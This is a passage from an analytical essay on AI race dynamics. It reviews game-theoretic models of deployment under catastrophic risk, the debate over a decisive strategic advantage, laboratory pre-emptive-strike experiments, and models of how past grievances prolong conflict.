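Much of the disagreement comes from the rule that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead assume that a lead improves a state's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory. They call a race more decisive when a small lead improves that chance by more, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are far apart and compete less, while others discover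 that they are close and cut their precautions drastically. On balance, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. A country that fears a decisive strategic advantage believes it is in a highly decisive race, so news of a rival's progress may make it less careful.

### How a shared catastrophe drops out of the comparison

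One might expect a large enough catastrophe to stop any race. Tan argues that it can't if the catastrophe would strike both sides equally. His model concerns two countries near the end of a race, each able to deploy an AGI. Let *π* be the probability that the AGI is safe, *V* its value to the winner, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the harm that each country suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the country that deploys first can expect

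*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the country that comes second can expect

−(1 − *π*)*D*.

A country prefers to deploy first if the first amount is larger than the second. The term (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both, so it cancels, which leaves

*πV* > *I*.

The size of *D* has no effect on the choice. Suppose that *π* is 0.8, *V* is 2, *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. Deploying first is worth −19.4 and coming second is worth −20, so the country deploys because it is better off by 0.6. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the two figures would be −199.4 and −200, and the country would still deploy because the difference would still be 0.6.

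With no rival, the country would deploy only if *V* were above 26.25, where the expected gain starts to outweigh the risk. With a rival, it deploys whenever *V* is above 1.25. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the upper limit but not the lower one. He concludes that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, even if it convinced everyone that the danger was real.

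### Whether the result survives if holding back helps

The cancellation depends on what a country expects to happen if it waits. Tan compares "I deploy" with "my rival deploys" and leaves out the case in which neither deploys, much as the British memorandum on the Seistan railway did.

Let *r* be the probability that the rival deploys if this country holds back, and count the outcome in which neither deploys as 0. Holding back is then worth −*r*(1 − *π*)*D*, and the country should deploy only if

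*πV* − *I* > (1 − *r*)(1 − *π*)*D*.

Unless *r* is exactly 1, the catastrophe again affects the comparison. In the example, the country should deploy only if it is more than 97% sure that its rival would otherwise do so. If *D* is 1,000, it must be more than 99.7% sure. So when the catastrophe would be great, even a small chance that the rival will hold back can deter the country from deploying.

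Fear of domination can undo this. In Tan's model, the loser gets nothing from a safe AGI but isn't harmed by it. Suppose instead that a country values being dominated at −50, half as bad as the original catastrophe. Holding back is then worth −60*r*, and the country should deploy if it thinks its rival is more than about 32% likely to do so. At that level of suspicion, fear of coming second causes the haste, and the cancellation contributes little.

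Tan defends his comparison by arguing that the race is already under way, so each country assumes its rival is accelerating. He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that waits survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. He accepts that the leader could go back to weighing the danger of catastrophe if reliable monitoring showed that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time. But a trailing country that learned its rival was about to finish might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

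The cancellation also requires both countries to think their AGIs would be equally safe. If a country gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival go first would add ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, which gives the country a reason to hurry. Tan calls this incentive the "saviour premium", and when *D* is 100 it is large enough to make the country deploy even if AGI is worth nothing to it. If the country instead gave its rival's system a 90% chance of being safe, it would let the rival go first unless *V* were above 13.75. But both countries can easily believe that they are the more careful one, and then both hurry to reduce the risk.

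The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues contains Tan's cancellation as a special case. Suppose that first place is worth 10 and second place 1, a careful country has a 30% chance of beating a hasty one, and each country loses 3 if either or both hurry. Against a hasty rival, a country gets 2.5 if it hurries and 0.7 if it is careful. It suffers the shared loss either way, so the difference of 1.8 stays the same however large that loss becomes. Against a careful rival, it gets 5.5 if it is also careful and 4.3 if it hurries. In this case its own haste causes the loss, so a larger catastrophe does deter it from hurrying.

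Abraham and colleagues assume that one hasty country is enough to cause the whole shared loss, which they list as a limitation of their model. If a second hasty country added more than 1.8 to the expected loss, each country would do better to be careful even against a hasty rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the danger depends on the winner's own precautions, so both states pause, whatever they expect of each other, if they think a catastrophe would be terrible enough.

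*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models several players who each choose how tightly to restrict a technology that they will later use against one another. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but make the technology less useful in the contest. If recklessness brings a big enough advantage, the players restrict the technology too little, even when they all fear being wiped out much more than they value winning. In any equilibrium in which the players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some care much more about safety than others.

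### Which competitor cuts corners

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds learning over time. Two states gain knowledge of a dangerous technology at random intervals, so the one behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A disaster is worth −1 to both states, victory is worth 0, and defeat is worth −*e*, where *e* is less than 1, so losing is never as bad as a disaster.

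The laggard's behaviour then depends on how strong the enmity is and how far behind it has fallen. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even with a risky system, it doesn't use one unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles on an unsafe system, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this with a foot race. Runners neck and neck have a fair chance of winning honestly, and those far behind give up, but a runner only a little behind may decide that a short cut is the only way to win.

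This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which close races are the most dangerous when everyone's capability is known. Capability never changes in their model, so a team level with its rival can get ahead only by cutting safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state can wait to learn more, and a state level with its rival is as likely as the rival to learn faster. A state that is behind can expect less from waiting, so it is more willing to gamble now.

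Better safety research can also backfire. According to the published summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if states are avoiding the riskiest versions of a technology, making those versions somewhat safer may tempt states to deploy them. The overall danger may then fall less than expected or even rise.

The main models disagree about whether a catastrophe deters because they assume different things about what holding back achieves.

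| Model | What holding back does to the danger | Does a worse catastrophe slow the race? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Lowers it if the careful team wins | Yes, because a rival's victory looks less bad by comparison |
| Tan | Nothing, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system | No |
| Abraham and colleagues | Prevents the shared cost, but only if the rival is careful too | Only if a country expects its rival to be careful |
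| Stafford and colleagues | Lowers it, because a state can learn more before it deploys | Yes, because defeat looks less bad by comparison |

Tan's bleak result therefore applies to a country that is nearly certain its rival will deploy and that cannot make the world safer by waiting. Leaders may come to believe both things late in a race, but they have less reason to while the rival is years from finishing or might agree to a limit.

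None of these models can distinguish fear from greed. A team hurries because of the gap between coming first and coming second, so a team that wants the prize behaves just like one that fears defeat if the gap is the same size. If the gap were small, neither would have much reason to hurry. Tan calculates that if the loser could count on half the gains, neither country would want to deploy ahead of the other. The argument for racing therefore holds only if the prize is very large and impossible to share.

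### The case for a decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. He thinks a country that falls behind in one or two technologies, such as hypersonic missiles or stealth aircraft, can make up for it elsewhere and preserve the balance of power, but that no strength elsewhere could make up for a rival's superintelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of "robust military superiority", which Mateusz treats as equivalent to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

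The argument depends on AI improving itself fast enough to turn a small lead into weapons, defences and hacking tools that the rival has never seen. The rival might not understand what has happened until it is too late to copy them.

The advantage might also be economic. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND (2026) gives a framework for distinguishing temporary gains from a self-reinforcing lead. RAND notes that AGI may differ from earlier general-purpose technologies in ways that let an early leader become permanently dominant. That possibility matters most to companies, which want customers and capital more than territory. But a company that dominated its market would still be far from able to dominate a country with an army.

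### The case against it

The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Kreps, argues that AI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. A nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet the United States can't safely invade it and has failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon says an AGI that multiplied American wealth would not change this, because wealth no longer enables a country to conquer a nuclear power.

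To escape this situation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. If there were 100 such targets and the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each one independently, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all. The attacker also could not test the plan in advance. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success for an untried operation with thousands of uncertain steps.

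The defender can also respond by adding decoys, moving its launchers at random and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. Against a missile shield, it can use weapons that don't fly like ordinary missiles. Russia appears to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because it worried about American missile defence.

Fearon concedes that no deterrent would be safe if an AI could control the minds of generals and presidents, though he considers this fanciful. He also accepts that if only one side could disable the other's communications, its conventional attack could be much more effective for a time, and that China might use better targeting against American forces in a war over Taiwan. He adds that the measures states take to protect their deterrents may bring new dangers. His argument gives nuclear powers a reason not to fear conquest,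 but it offers much less reassurance to a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on its behalf, and none to a company losing its market.

Fearon's argument is also weaker if AI advances very suddenly. Hiding weapons and building new ones takes years, so a state whose rival pulled ahead within months might not have enough time unless it had prepared beforehand. But nuclear powers can begin now, and many of the measures he describes need no advanced AI. A decisive advantage over a well-prepared nuclear power therefore looks unlikely, even if AI can improve itself quickly.

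A lead might not last long enough to matter. AI Frontiers, in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, points out that breakaway dominance requires a breakthrough that its owner can protect. A trained model is a computer file that a spy can copy, and rivals can learn from a leader's published research. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it can, and try to make better use of the technology. Such a "fast follower" would prefer espionage to racing.

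A country might still be unable to copy everything it needs, since a stolen model is of limited use without enough chips to run it. *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sets out a framework for how either the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence through AGI.

Deployment also takes time. An AI might design an excellent swarm of drones in a day, but Fearon notes that a country would still have to build factories, train soldiers and settle thousands of disputes between organisations before it could use the drones. Mueller assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread widely through major economies and armed forces. Advocates of racing can answer that AGI would speed up the building too. That answer is more convincing for software, including hacking tools, than for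 fleets and factories, because AGI would do least to speed up the steps that depend on persuading people and changing institutions.

### Racing for a prize that may not exist

Leaders act on the prize they expect. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, both teams might believe that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster when it would really be half as bad. With a gap of 0.3 between the teams, this mistake leads the leader to cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.3, the same level it would choose if the belief were true. Writing about conflict over AI, Mueller likewise argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI and its effects matter more for stability than the facts do.

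Exercises at RAND offer a little evidence of this. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants advised the American government after the arrival of an AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage called for a more aggressive response, one that would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises show how a belief about the prize can become an argument for skipping checks, but the belief may not have caused the advice, since people who already favoured a tough line may also have been readier to believe in the advantage.

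A group's haste also depends on what it believes about its rival. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aimed to make practical use of AI, not to achieve AGI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage and secure lasting supremacy. If Chan is right, Americans may be hurrying to beat a rival that has a different goal. Rendall and colleagues warn that this haste could still change China's goal.

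Mateusz describes what might follow if the United States and China raced for a decisive advantage that neither could get. They might make roughly equal progress and end up in something like the Cold War, with more powerful weapons, proxy wars and the risk of a larger war between them. Or the United States might gain a limited advantage that let it win a war with heavy losses but not impose its values on China. Mateusz also notes that an AI could devastate human civilisation even if it couldn't deliver victory to the country that built it.

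## What experiments show about fear and striking first

Experimenters can separate fear from greed more cleanly than mathematical models or historical cases allow, because they can remove the threat without changing anything else. Psychologists and economists have done this with games played for small sums of money. Most of the games are about pre-emptive strikes, but a few also let players build up weapons beforehand, which is closer to an AI race.

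### A game with nothing to gain from attack

*Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013) introduced the game that most later researchers have used. Two strangers sit at separate computers with 1,500 yen each, about 10 US dollars. For 60 seconds, each can press a red button or leave it alone. If neither presses, both keep all their money. The first to press pays 100 yen, makes the other player lose 1,000 yen, and disables that player's button. The striker doesn't receive the 1,000 yen, so a strike leaves the striker with 1,400 yen and the victim with 500.

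Striking therefore earns nothing, and its only use is to stop the other player from striking first. If the other player strikes with probability *p*, and two players who both strike are equally likely to be first, waiting is worth 1,500 − 1,000*p* yen on average and striking is worth 1,400 − 450*p*. Striking is the better choice if *p* is above about 18%, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

A player might also strike out of spite, since some people will pay 100 yen to finish 900 yen ahead of a stranger. To measure spite, Simunovic and colleagues gave some players an opponent who had no button. Those players had nothing to fear, so only spite or a mistake could make them strike. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports that about half the players struck when both had a button, but only 1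 in 26 did when the opponent had none.

In the 2017 experiment, 176 Japanese students played for lower stakes. Each started with 1,000 yen and lost 500 if struck, so a player had to see a higher chance that their partner would try to strike, 33%, before striking first made financial sense. Only 34 students (19%) struck. Both players in every pair had a working button this time, so the researchers had to infer the motive from a questionnaire. Only five of the 34 said that a successful strike would please them more than mutual restraint. The strikers also reported more worry that their partner would be faster, at 5.5 on a seven-point scale against 3.7 for the others. But they answered after the game, and may have recalled more worry than they had felt in order to justify striking.

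A Chinese experiment separated the two motives less clearly. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, Liu, Song and Li (2022) found that 57% of players struck when both could, but 32% still struck when their opponent could do nothing. The instructions may explain some of the strikes against powerless opponents. Players read that the button would stop the other person from causing them a loss, which made little sense when that person had no button. Even so, the threat raised the strike rate by 24 percentage points, compared with 46 in the original experiment.

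Liu and colleagues then offered their players a second, blue button. Pressing it cost both players a little and prevented any further attack. With this option, only 13% of those facing a threat pressed red, while 46% pressed blue. So most people who would have struck first seem to have wanted protection, and chose a less harmful way to get it when they could. This supports Jervis's view that a security dilemma is milder when defence looks different from attack.

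Psychologists disagree about which emotion matters most. Nir Halevy concluded from his experiments that pre-emptive strikes have more to do with a lack of hope than with fear, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he teaches. Liu and colleagues found that fear made strikes more likely and hope made them less likely. They measured hope by how strongly players hoped the other person would not press the button, which is hard to tell apart from worrying that they would.

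### Whether people fear other groups more

If people were primed to fear any group but their own, they should strike outsiders more often than insiders. Simunovic expected this result in *The Preemptive Strike Game*, her thesis on these experiments. The researchers created groups with no history and nothing to compete for, which psychologists call minimal groups. In the 2017 experiment, they grouped students by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Students felt slightly closer to those who shared their taste but struck both kinds of opponent at the same rate, 19.3%. In 2013, the rates were 29% for insiders and 32% for outsiders, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 2017 experiment was designed to detect a gap of 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a small bias.

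An experiment with real nationalities gave a different result. In *War or Peace?* (2017), Jing, Gries and colleagues had 320 students from the United States, China and Japan play against one another, with only a flag to identify the opponent. Chinese students struck Japanese opponents 20 percentage points more often than they struck fellow Chinese, and Americans 12 points more often. Japanese students struck Chinese opponents 25 points more often than they struck fellow Japanese, and Americans 11 points more often. The American students treated all three nationalities alike.

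In the same experiment, the students guessed how many opponents of each nationality would strike. The average guess ranged from 34%, for Chinese students facing other Chinese, to 62%, for Japanese students facing Chinese. Given the sums at stake, a player who cared only about money should have struck if the chance of the opponent striking was above 18% to 25%, depending on the country. All of these averages were above that threshold, yet players often struck less frequently than they expected their opponents to. Jing and colleagues suggest that fairness or moral scruples held some of them back.

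Most of the strikes between nations also seem to have been defensive. When strikers were later offered a blue button, more than half in each country switched to it. But 24% of all the Japanese students still chose to harm a Chinese opponent, and 15% of the Chinese students chose to harm a Japanese one. Hostility rather than fear probably motivated some of the strikes between these two countries.

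News about a rival may also affect whether people strike first. Jing and colleagues showed 127 American adults one of two short CNN interviews about economic ties with China. After the gloomier interview, the Americans struck Chinese opponents 13 percentage points more often than Japanese ones. After the more hopeful interview, the gap was 3 points, which could have been chance. The evidence that the interviews caused the difference between these gaps was borderline. The gloomy interview seemed to work by making viewers angry about China's rise, and it had no clear effect on their trust in China. An angry public may therefore support a strike for reasons largely unrelated to feeling unsafe.

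The largest of these experiments found no such bias in attacks. Kashihara and Shimizu (2024), in *Does the Presence of Immigrants Increase Perceived Threat?*, told 1,153 Japanese adults that their opponent was either Japanese or an immigrant. Each player could attack, pay to block an attack, or do neither. Attacking offered no protection, since pressing first gave no advantage and two players who attacked each other both suffered. Players attacked 13.6% of Japanese opponents and 13.0% of immigrants. They defended themselves against 41.5% of Japanese opponents and 47.8% of immigrants, but this difference fell just short of the strict standard of evidence that Kashihara and Shimizu had set in advance. Many players were wary enough to pay for protection, about three times as many as attacked. The label "immigrant" may have been too vague to alarm anyone, and players stood to lose only about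 80 yen.

### When groups make the decision

Governments and companies decide as groups, and earlier research had found that people expect groups to be more aggressive than individuals. Mifune, Hizen and colleagues (2016) therefore predicted in *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* that players would strike groups more often than individuals. Some of their 399 students played alone, and others played in teams of three that had five minutes to talk in a soundproof room before deciding together. Everyone started with 500 yen and lost 400 if struck.

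The prediction failed. The table gives strike rates from three of the experiments. The rates for this experiment were calculated from the published test statistics.

| Experiment | Who faced whom | Share who struck |
|---|---|---|
| *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* | A student facing one who liked the same painter | 19% |
| | A student facing one who liked the other painter | 19% |
| Mifune and colleagues | One person facing one person | 42% |
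| | One person facing a team of three | 34% |
| | A team of three facing one person | 72% |
| | A team of three facing a team of three | 44% |
| Kashihara and Shimizu | A Japanese adult facing another Japanese | 14% |
| | A Japanese adult facing an immigrant | 13% |

People who faced a team were no more likely to strike than people who faced one person. The teams that faced a lone player struck most, although they had the advantage in numbers. Mifune and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The team had more at stake, because a lone player could cost it 1,200 yen in total but had only 400 to lose. The teams may also have assumed, wrongly, that a lone player would be frightened of them and likely to strike. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, a powerful group may attack a weaker one because it overestimates how frightened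 the weaker one is.

*Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments on groups with Chinese university students. In the first, players who faced a possible attack felt much more fear, and more hope, but were no more likely to strike. To make the groups more like real ones, one of the later experiments added punishment and the other added a leader. In both, threatened players tended to strike first, and those who felt more fear were more likely to do so. Fear alone may therefore not be enough to make a group attack, and whether members act on it may depend on how the group is organised. Governments and companies have leaders and ways to punish dissent, so the later experiments resemble them more closely.

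*What Makes People Go to War?* (Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, 2015) also studied conflict between groups. It found that the wish to protect their own group led people to attack an outside threat before it had done anything. Removing the threat reduced aggression to what the paper calls "full peace". This is the best evidence from studies of groups that fear rather than greed drives first strikes.

### Arming before striking

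A strike in these games disarms an opponent, but players can't build up strength beforehand. Economists have studied longer games. *Trust on the Brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) describes a first-strike game in which two players earn money over many rounds, and either can disable the other at any time. The victim loses all past earnings and most future ones, and can't strike back. The attacker gains nothing.

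*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) reports that up to 80% of players struck in this game, although players who cared only about money would never do so. Abbink and de Haan found no pure nastiness among players but a strong fear of it. They also found that mutual trust could make players considerably less hostile.

Abbink, Dong and Huang added an arms race. In each of 12 rounds, a player could earn a few Australian dollars from a lottery and spend one dollar on a "rocket". A player with more rockets than their opponent could pay $1.50 to disable that opponent. If the two players had the same number, a strike by either destroyed both. After the twelfth round, they had one last chance to strike. Rockets had no other use, so players who cared only about money, and knew that their opponents did too, would never have bought one.

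In the basic version, players spent an average of $7.22 on rockets, out of a possible $12. In 12 of the 29 pairs, both players bought a rocket in every round and stayed level. In the other 17, one player got ahead. Nine of these leaders struck as soon as they were a rocket ahead, four struck later, and four pairs stayed at peace. Leaders who struck gained only freedom from the threat and from the expense of more rockets. Three of the strikes came in the last round, when the weaker player could no longer do any harm, so at least those three look more like spite than fear.

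Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature at a time.

| Version of the game | Pairs in which someone struck | Average spent on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) | $7.22 |
| Players can't see each other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) | $2.43 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) | $3.27 |

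Hiding the rockets made players much less likely to strike, because an attacker could no longer be sure of winning. But players kept buying rockets at about the same rate. The secrecy around leading AI companies' unreleased models could similarly discourage a rival from attacking without giving it a reason to stop building.

A head start made strikes more common. In 9 of the 30 pairs, the player who started ahead struck in the first round, before the other had done anything. These strikes look preventive, because a rival with fewer rockets was not yet a danger but might have become one. Of the 21 strikes, 15 came when the gap was only half a rocket. Seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace had a gap of at least one and a half rockets. A leader with a wide margin may have felt safe enough to leave the other player alone. That would support Aschenbrenner's hope that a comfortable lead leaves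 room for caution, but nine peaceful pairs are too few to confirm this, and the player behind couldn't do anything desperate in the laboratory.

Trade made strikes less common but had no clear effect on spending. In each round until someone struck, the two players could agree to divide seven dollars, which was always more than their combined lottery winnings. If they agreed, they took their shares in place of the winnings, and the pairs that stayed at peace usually split the money evenly. A player who struck gave up this trade and had only the lottery from then on. Cutting a rival off from chips or markets may therefore remove one of its reasons not to strike, even if it also slows the rival down.

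The same three economists later studied a declining power that must choose between fighting now and bargaining with a rival that will soon be stronger. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), players fought less often when the coming shift in power was smaller and when the rising side could make binding promises. Communication and repeated dealings also made war less likely.

### From students to governments and companies

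Players in these games risk only about the price of a meal, while a government might lose its independence. Fear should be stronger when there is more to lose, and players struck less in 2017, when a strike took half the victim's money, than in 2013, when it took two-thirds. But with the 2013 stakes, about half the players struck in one study and only about 30% in another, so the size of the loss can't be the whole explanation. A real strike would also cost far more and be less certain to work. In the button game, the attacker spends 100 yen and the victim can never retaliate, whereas a nuclear power could retaliate against an attack on its data centres. In the 2019 experiment, nobody struck when the rockets were visible and both players had the same number.

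Most of the players were also students, who had no office to protect and no advisers. Jing and colleagues think leaders share the same psychology because they grew up in the same societies, but add that partisanship may matter more to politicians, and honour to soldiers. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* warns that its students came from a society with strong norms against aggression. A leader who tells followers that an attack is necessary for their defence might weaken those norms.

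In most versions of the button game, opponents play a single round and can't talk. Governments can send envoys, inspect each other's facilities and retaliate years later. The experiments on trust, trade and communication suggest that such contacts reduce strikes, so the strike rates in games without communication are probably too high for rivals who deal with each other regularly. Those rates may be a better guide to a crisis in which leaders have minutes to decide and no reliable way to reach the other side.

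We can therefore infer little from the percentages about how often a government would attack. The effect of removing the threat is more likely to apply to governments, because it appeared in Japan and China, with individuals and with groups. It supports part of the claim about AI, that people who don't want to harm a rival may do so out of fear. The evidence that fear makes people seek overpowering strength is weaker. It comes mainly from the rocket game, in which many players armed only enough to match their opponent. Abbink and colleagues also never tested how much a player would arm against an opponent who couldn't attack.

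### Role-played AI races

Role-playing exercises add the teams, bargaining and long time spans that the button games leave out. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies over several turns. They choose which technologies to develop and can make agreements or work against one another, and facilitators decide the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. It reports that races between the teams were destabilising and that cybersecurity was often critical. It also reports that international agreements came up repeatedly, along with doubts about whether they would hold.

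The agreements show that players who feel pressure to race will still negotiate if the rules let them, which the button games don't. But the 43 games are weaker evidence about causes than the experiments, because the findings rest on what facilitators noticed, and the facilitators also helped decide how each game unfolded. Players may have raced because they feared the other teams, because they wanted to win, or because they thought an AI exercise was supposed to contain a race. The RAND exercises on the arrival of AGI have the same weakness. Organisers could separate these motives by telling some teams halfway through that their rivals had dropped out and seeing whether those teams slowed down.

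## How memories of past harm prolong conflict

Most of the players in these experiments were strangers with no shared history. The exception was the experiment with national flags, in which Chinese and Japanese students struck each other far more often than they struck their compatriots. Rival governments also have a shared history, and their memory of it affects how dangerous each thinks the other is.

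Horowitz (1985), in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict*, drew on dozens of divided societies to link ethnic hostility to the fear of domination. The fear grew as colonies approached independence. People in Kenya feared "Kikuyu domination", those in Zambia "Bemba domination" and those in Mauritius "Hindu domination". Horowitz wrote that everywhere they equated domination with political control. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, quote his conclusion that this fear drove groups towards "the acquisition of power as an end".

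This is closer to the claim about AI than any of the laboratory results, where many players armed only enough to match their opponent. Groups in the new states could not settle for parity, because a group that didn't control the government might have to live under one that did. According to Adam Brown's notes on the book, Horowitz thought that besides fearing domination, groups also wanted power for prestige, because it confirmed their worth. Brown adds that many groups with a reputation for being "backward" feared they would die out if they fell behind.

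### How one mistake can start a long conflict

Acemoglu and Wolitzky built a model to explain why such fears persist and eventually fade. Two groups take turns acting, with a new generation each turn. Each generation sees a sign of how the other group has just treated it, responds, and then decides how to treat the other group's next generation. A normal group is in a trust dilemma, so it wants peace unless it expects the other group to fight. But each group has a probability *μ*₀ of being bad, which means it is always aggressive.

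A peaceful act may also look hostile, with probability *π*. The other side may misread it, a leader may blunder, or a few extremists may attack against their own group's wishes. Each generation sees only the latest sign, so it may know that there is a conflict without knowing when it began or who began it.

Suppose that a generation sees hostility *t* turns after the two groups last made a fresh start. It should then believe that the other group is bad with probability

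*μ*ₜ = *μ*₀ / [*μ*₀ + (1 − *μ*₀)(1 − (1 − *π*)^*t*)].

The term 1 − (1 − *π*)^*t* is the chance that at least one misperception has happened by time *t*, and one is enough to start a conflict between two normal groups.

Let *P* be a group's payoff from mutual peace, *F* its payoff when both groups fight, and *L* its payoff from being peaceful towards an aggressor. A normal group will risk a peaceful act if its belief is below the cutoff

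*μ*\* = 1 − (*F* − *L*) / [(1 − *π*)(*P* − *L*)].

In one example, mutual peace is worth 3, mutual aggression 2, attacking a peaceful group 2, and being attacked while peaceful 0. Misperceptions happen 10% of the time. A peaceful act earns 3 if the other group is normal and reads the act correctly, and nothing otherwise, so on average it is worth 2.7 × (1 − *μ*). Aggression earns 2 either way, so peace is the better choice only if *μ* is below about 0.26.

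If each group begins with a 10% suspicion that the other is bad, they start out at peace. If the next generation sees hostility, its suspicion jumps to 53%, well above the cutoff, so it fights. The generation after that also sees hostility, but its suspicion is lower, at 37%, because there have now been two chances for a mistake. Suspicion falls to 29% a turn later and to 24% the turn after that. The generation at 24% is below the cutoff, so it acts peacefully even though it has just seen hostility. If the other group is normal and reads the gesture correctly, the conflict ends, and a new cycle of four turns begins.

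The table applies Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formulas to three levels of initial suspicion.

| Initial suspicion that the other group is bad | Suspicion after hostility on the first turn | Turns in a cycle | Share of encounters that turn hostile between two normal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 4 | 23% |
| 20% | 71% | 12 | 46% |
| 25% | 77% | 29 | 70% |

Raising the initial suspicion from 10% to 20% triples the length of the cycle. The groups are equally peaceful in every row, and misperceptions are equally common. Only the initial suspicion differs, and past harm could raise it. If it is above 26%, the groups never try peace.

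Reducing misperceptions lowers hostility only up to a point. With 10% initial suspicion, cutting the misperception rate from 10% to 1% lowers the share of hostile encounters only from 23% to 12%, and the share stays near 12% however rare misperceptions become. When misperceptions are rare, hostility looks like strong evidence of bad intentions, so each conflict lasts much longer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that hostility between normal groups disappears only if misperceptions and initial suspicion both become very small. Better intelligence about a rival may therefore do little to reduce hostility unless it also makes the rival seem less threatening.

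### Why the conflict ends, and when it might not

The fighting stops in this model because it is eventually no longer evidence about what either group is like. The first hostile act is fairly unlikely to be a mistake, so suspicion rises. But after many turns, a mistake has almost certainly happened at some point, so there would be fighting even if both groups were normal. Suspicion then falls back towards its initial level, which was low enough for peace.

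Limited memory is necessary for the conflict to start. If a group knew that the other side had misread its peaceful act, it would see that the hostile reply was no sign of bad character and make peace at once. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, leaders who feel sure the other group started the conflict tend to fight, while those who are unsure are peaceful.

The cycles still occur if groups remember several past turns, or even massacres from centuries ago, as long as they forget some earlier grievances. They also occur if nobody knows how long ago the last fresh start was. In that version, a normal group that sees hostility sometimes offers peace, at random. With the payoffs in the example, the chance of an offer on any turn is about 24% if initial suspicion is 10%, and about 4% if it is 20%.

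Acemoglu and Wolitzky apply their theory to Colombia. In the 1940s the Conservative party feared that the growing popularity of the Liberals would shut it out of power for good. After the murder of the Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán in 1948, crowds rioted in Bogotá. Conservatives took the riots for a Liberal move against them, and the two sides fought a civil war known as La Violencia. The war gave way in 1957 to a power-sharing agreement, which some of the most hard-line leaders negotiated. This history fits the model, but also other explanations. The political scientist Jonathan Hartlyn, whom they quote, mentions the parties' horror at the violence as well as what they had learned about each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky accept that showing their mechanism ends conflicts would take serious empirical work.

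Peace is also easier to reach in the model than it would be in a race for a decisive strategic advantage, because the model's groups can always try again. In such a race, a government that wrongly trusted a rival might get no second chance. If being attacked while peaceful is worth −4, the value given earlier to domination, instead of 0, the cutoff falls from 26% to about 5%. Two groups with a 10% suspicion of each other would then never try peace.

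*War Signals* (Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti, 2013) reaches a darker conclusion even without such high stakes. In its model, group A decides in each generation whether to attack group B. If there is no war, members of the two groups trade, which works well only if they trust each other. Group B knows the full history of war and peace and uses it to judge whether A is cooperative by nature. But accidents sometimes cause a war or prevent one that A would have started.

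Each war lowers B's trust, so fewer people in B cooperate in trade, and A has less to lose from the next war. Below a certain level of trust, A attacks whenever it can, even if it is cooperative by nature. Cooperative and hostile groups then behave the same way, so B learns nothing from watching A, and no length of peace can restore its trust. Rohner and colleagues call this a "war trap".

If accidents of both sorts have the same probability *λ*, the chance that a cooperative group A ends up in the trap is

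(*λ* / (1 − *λ*))^*n*,

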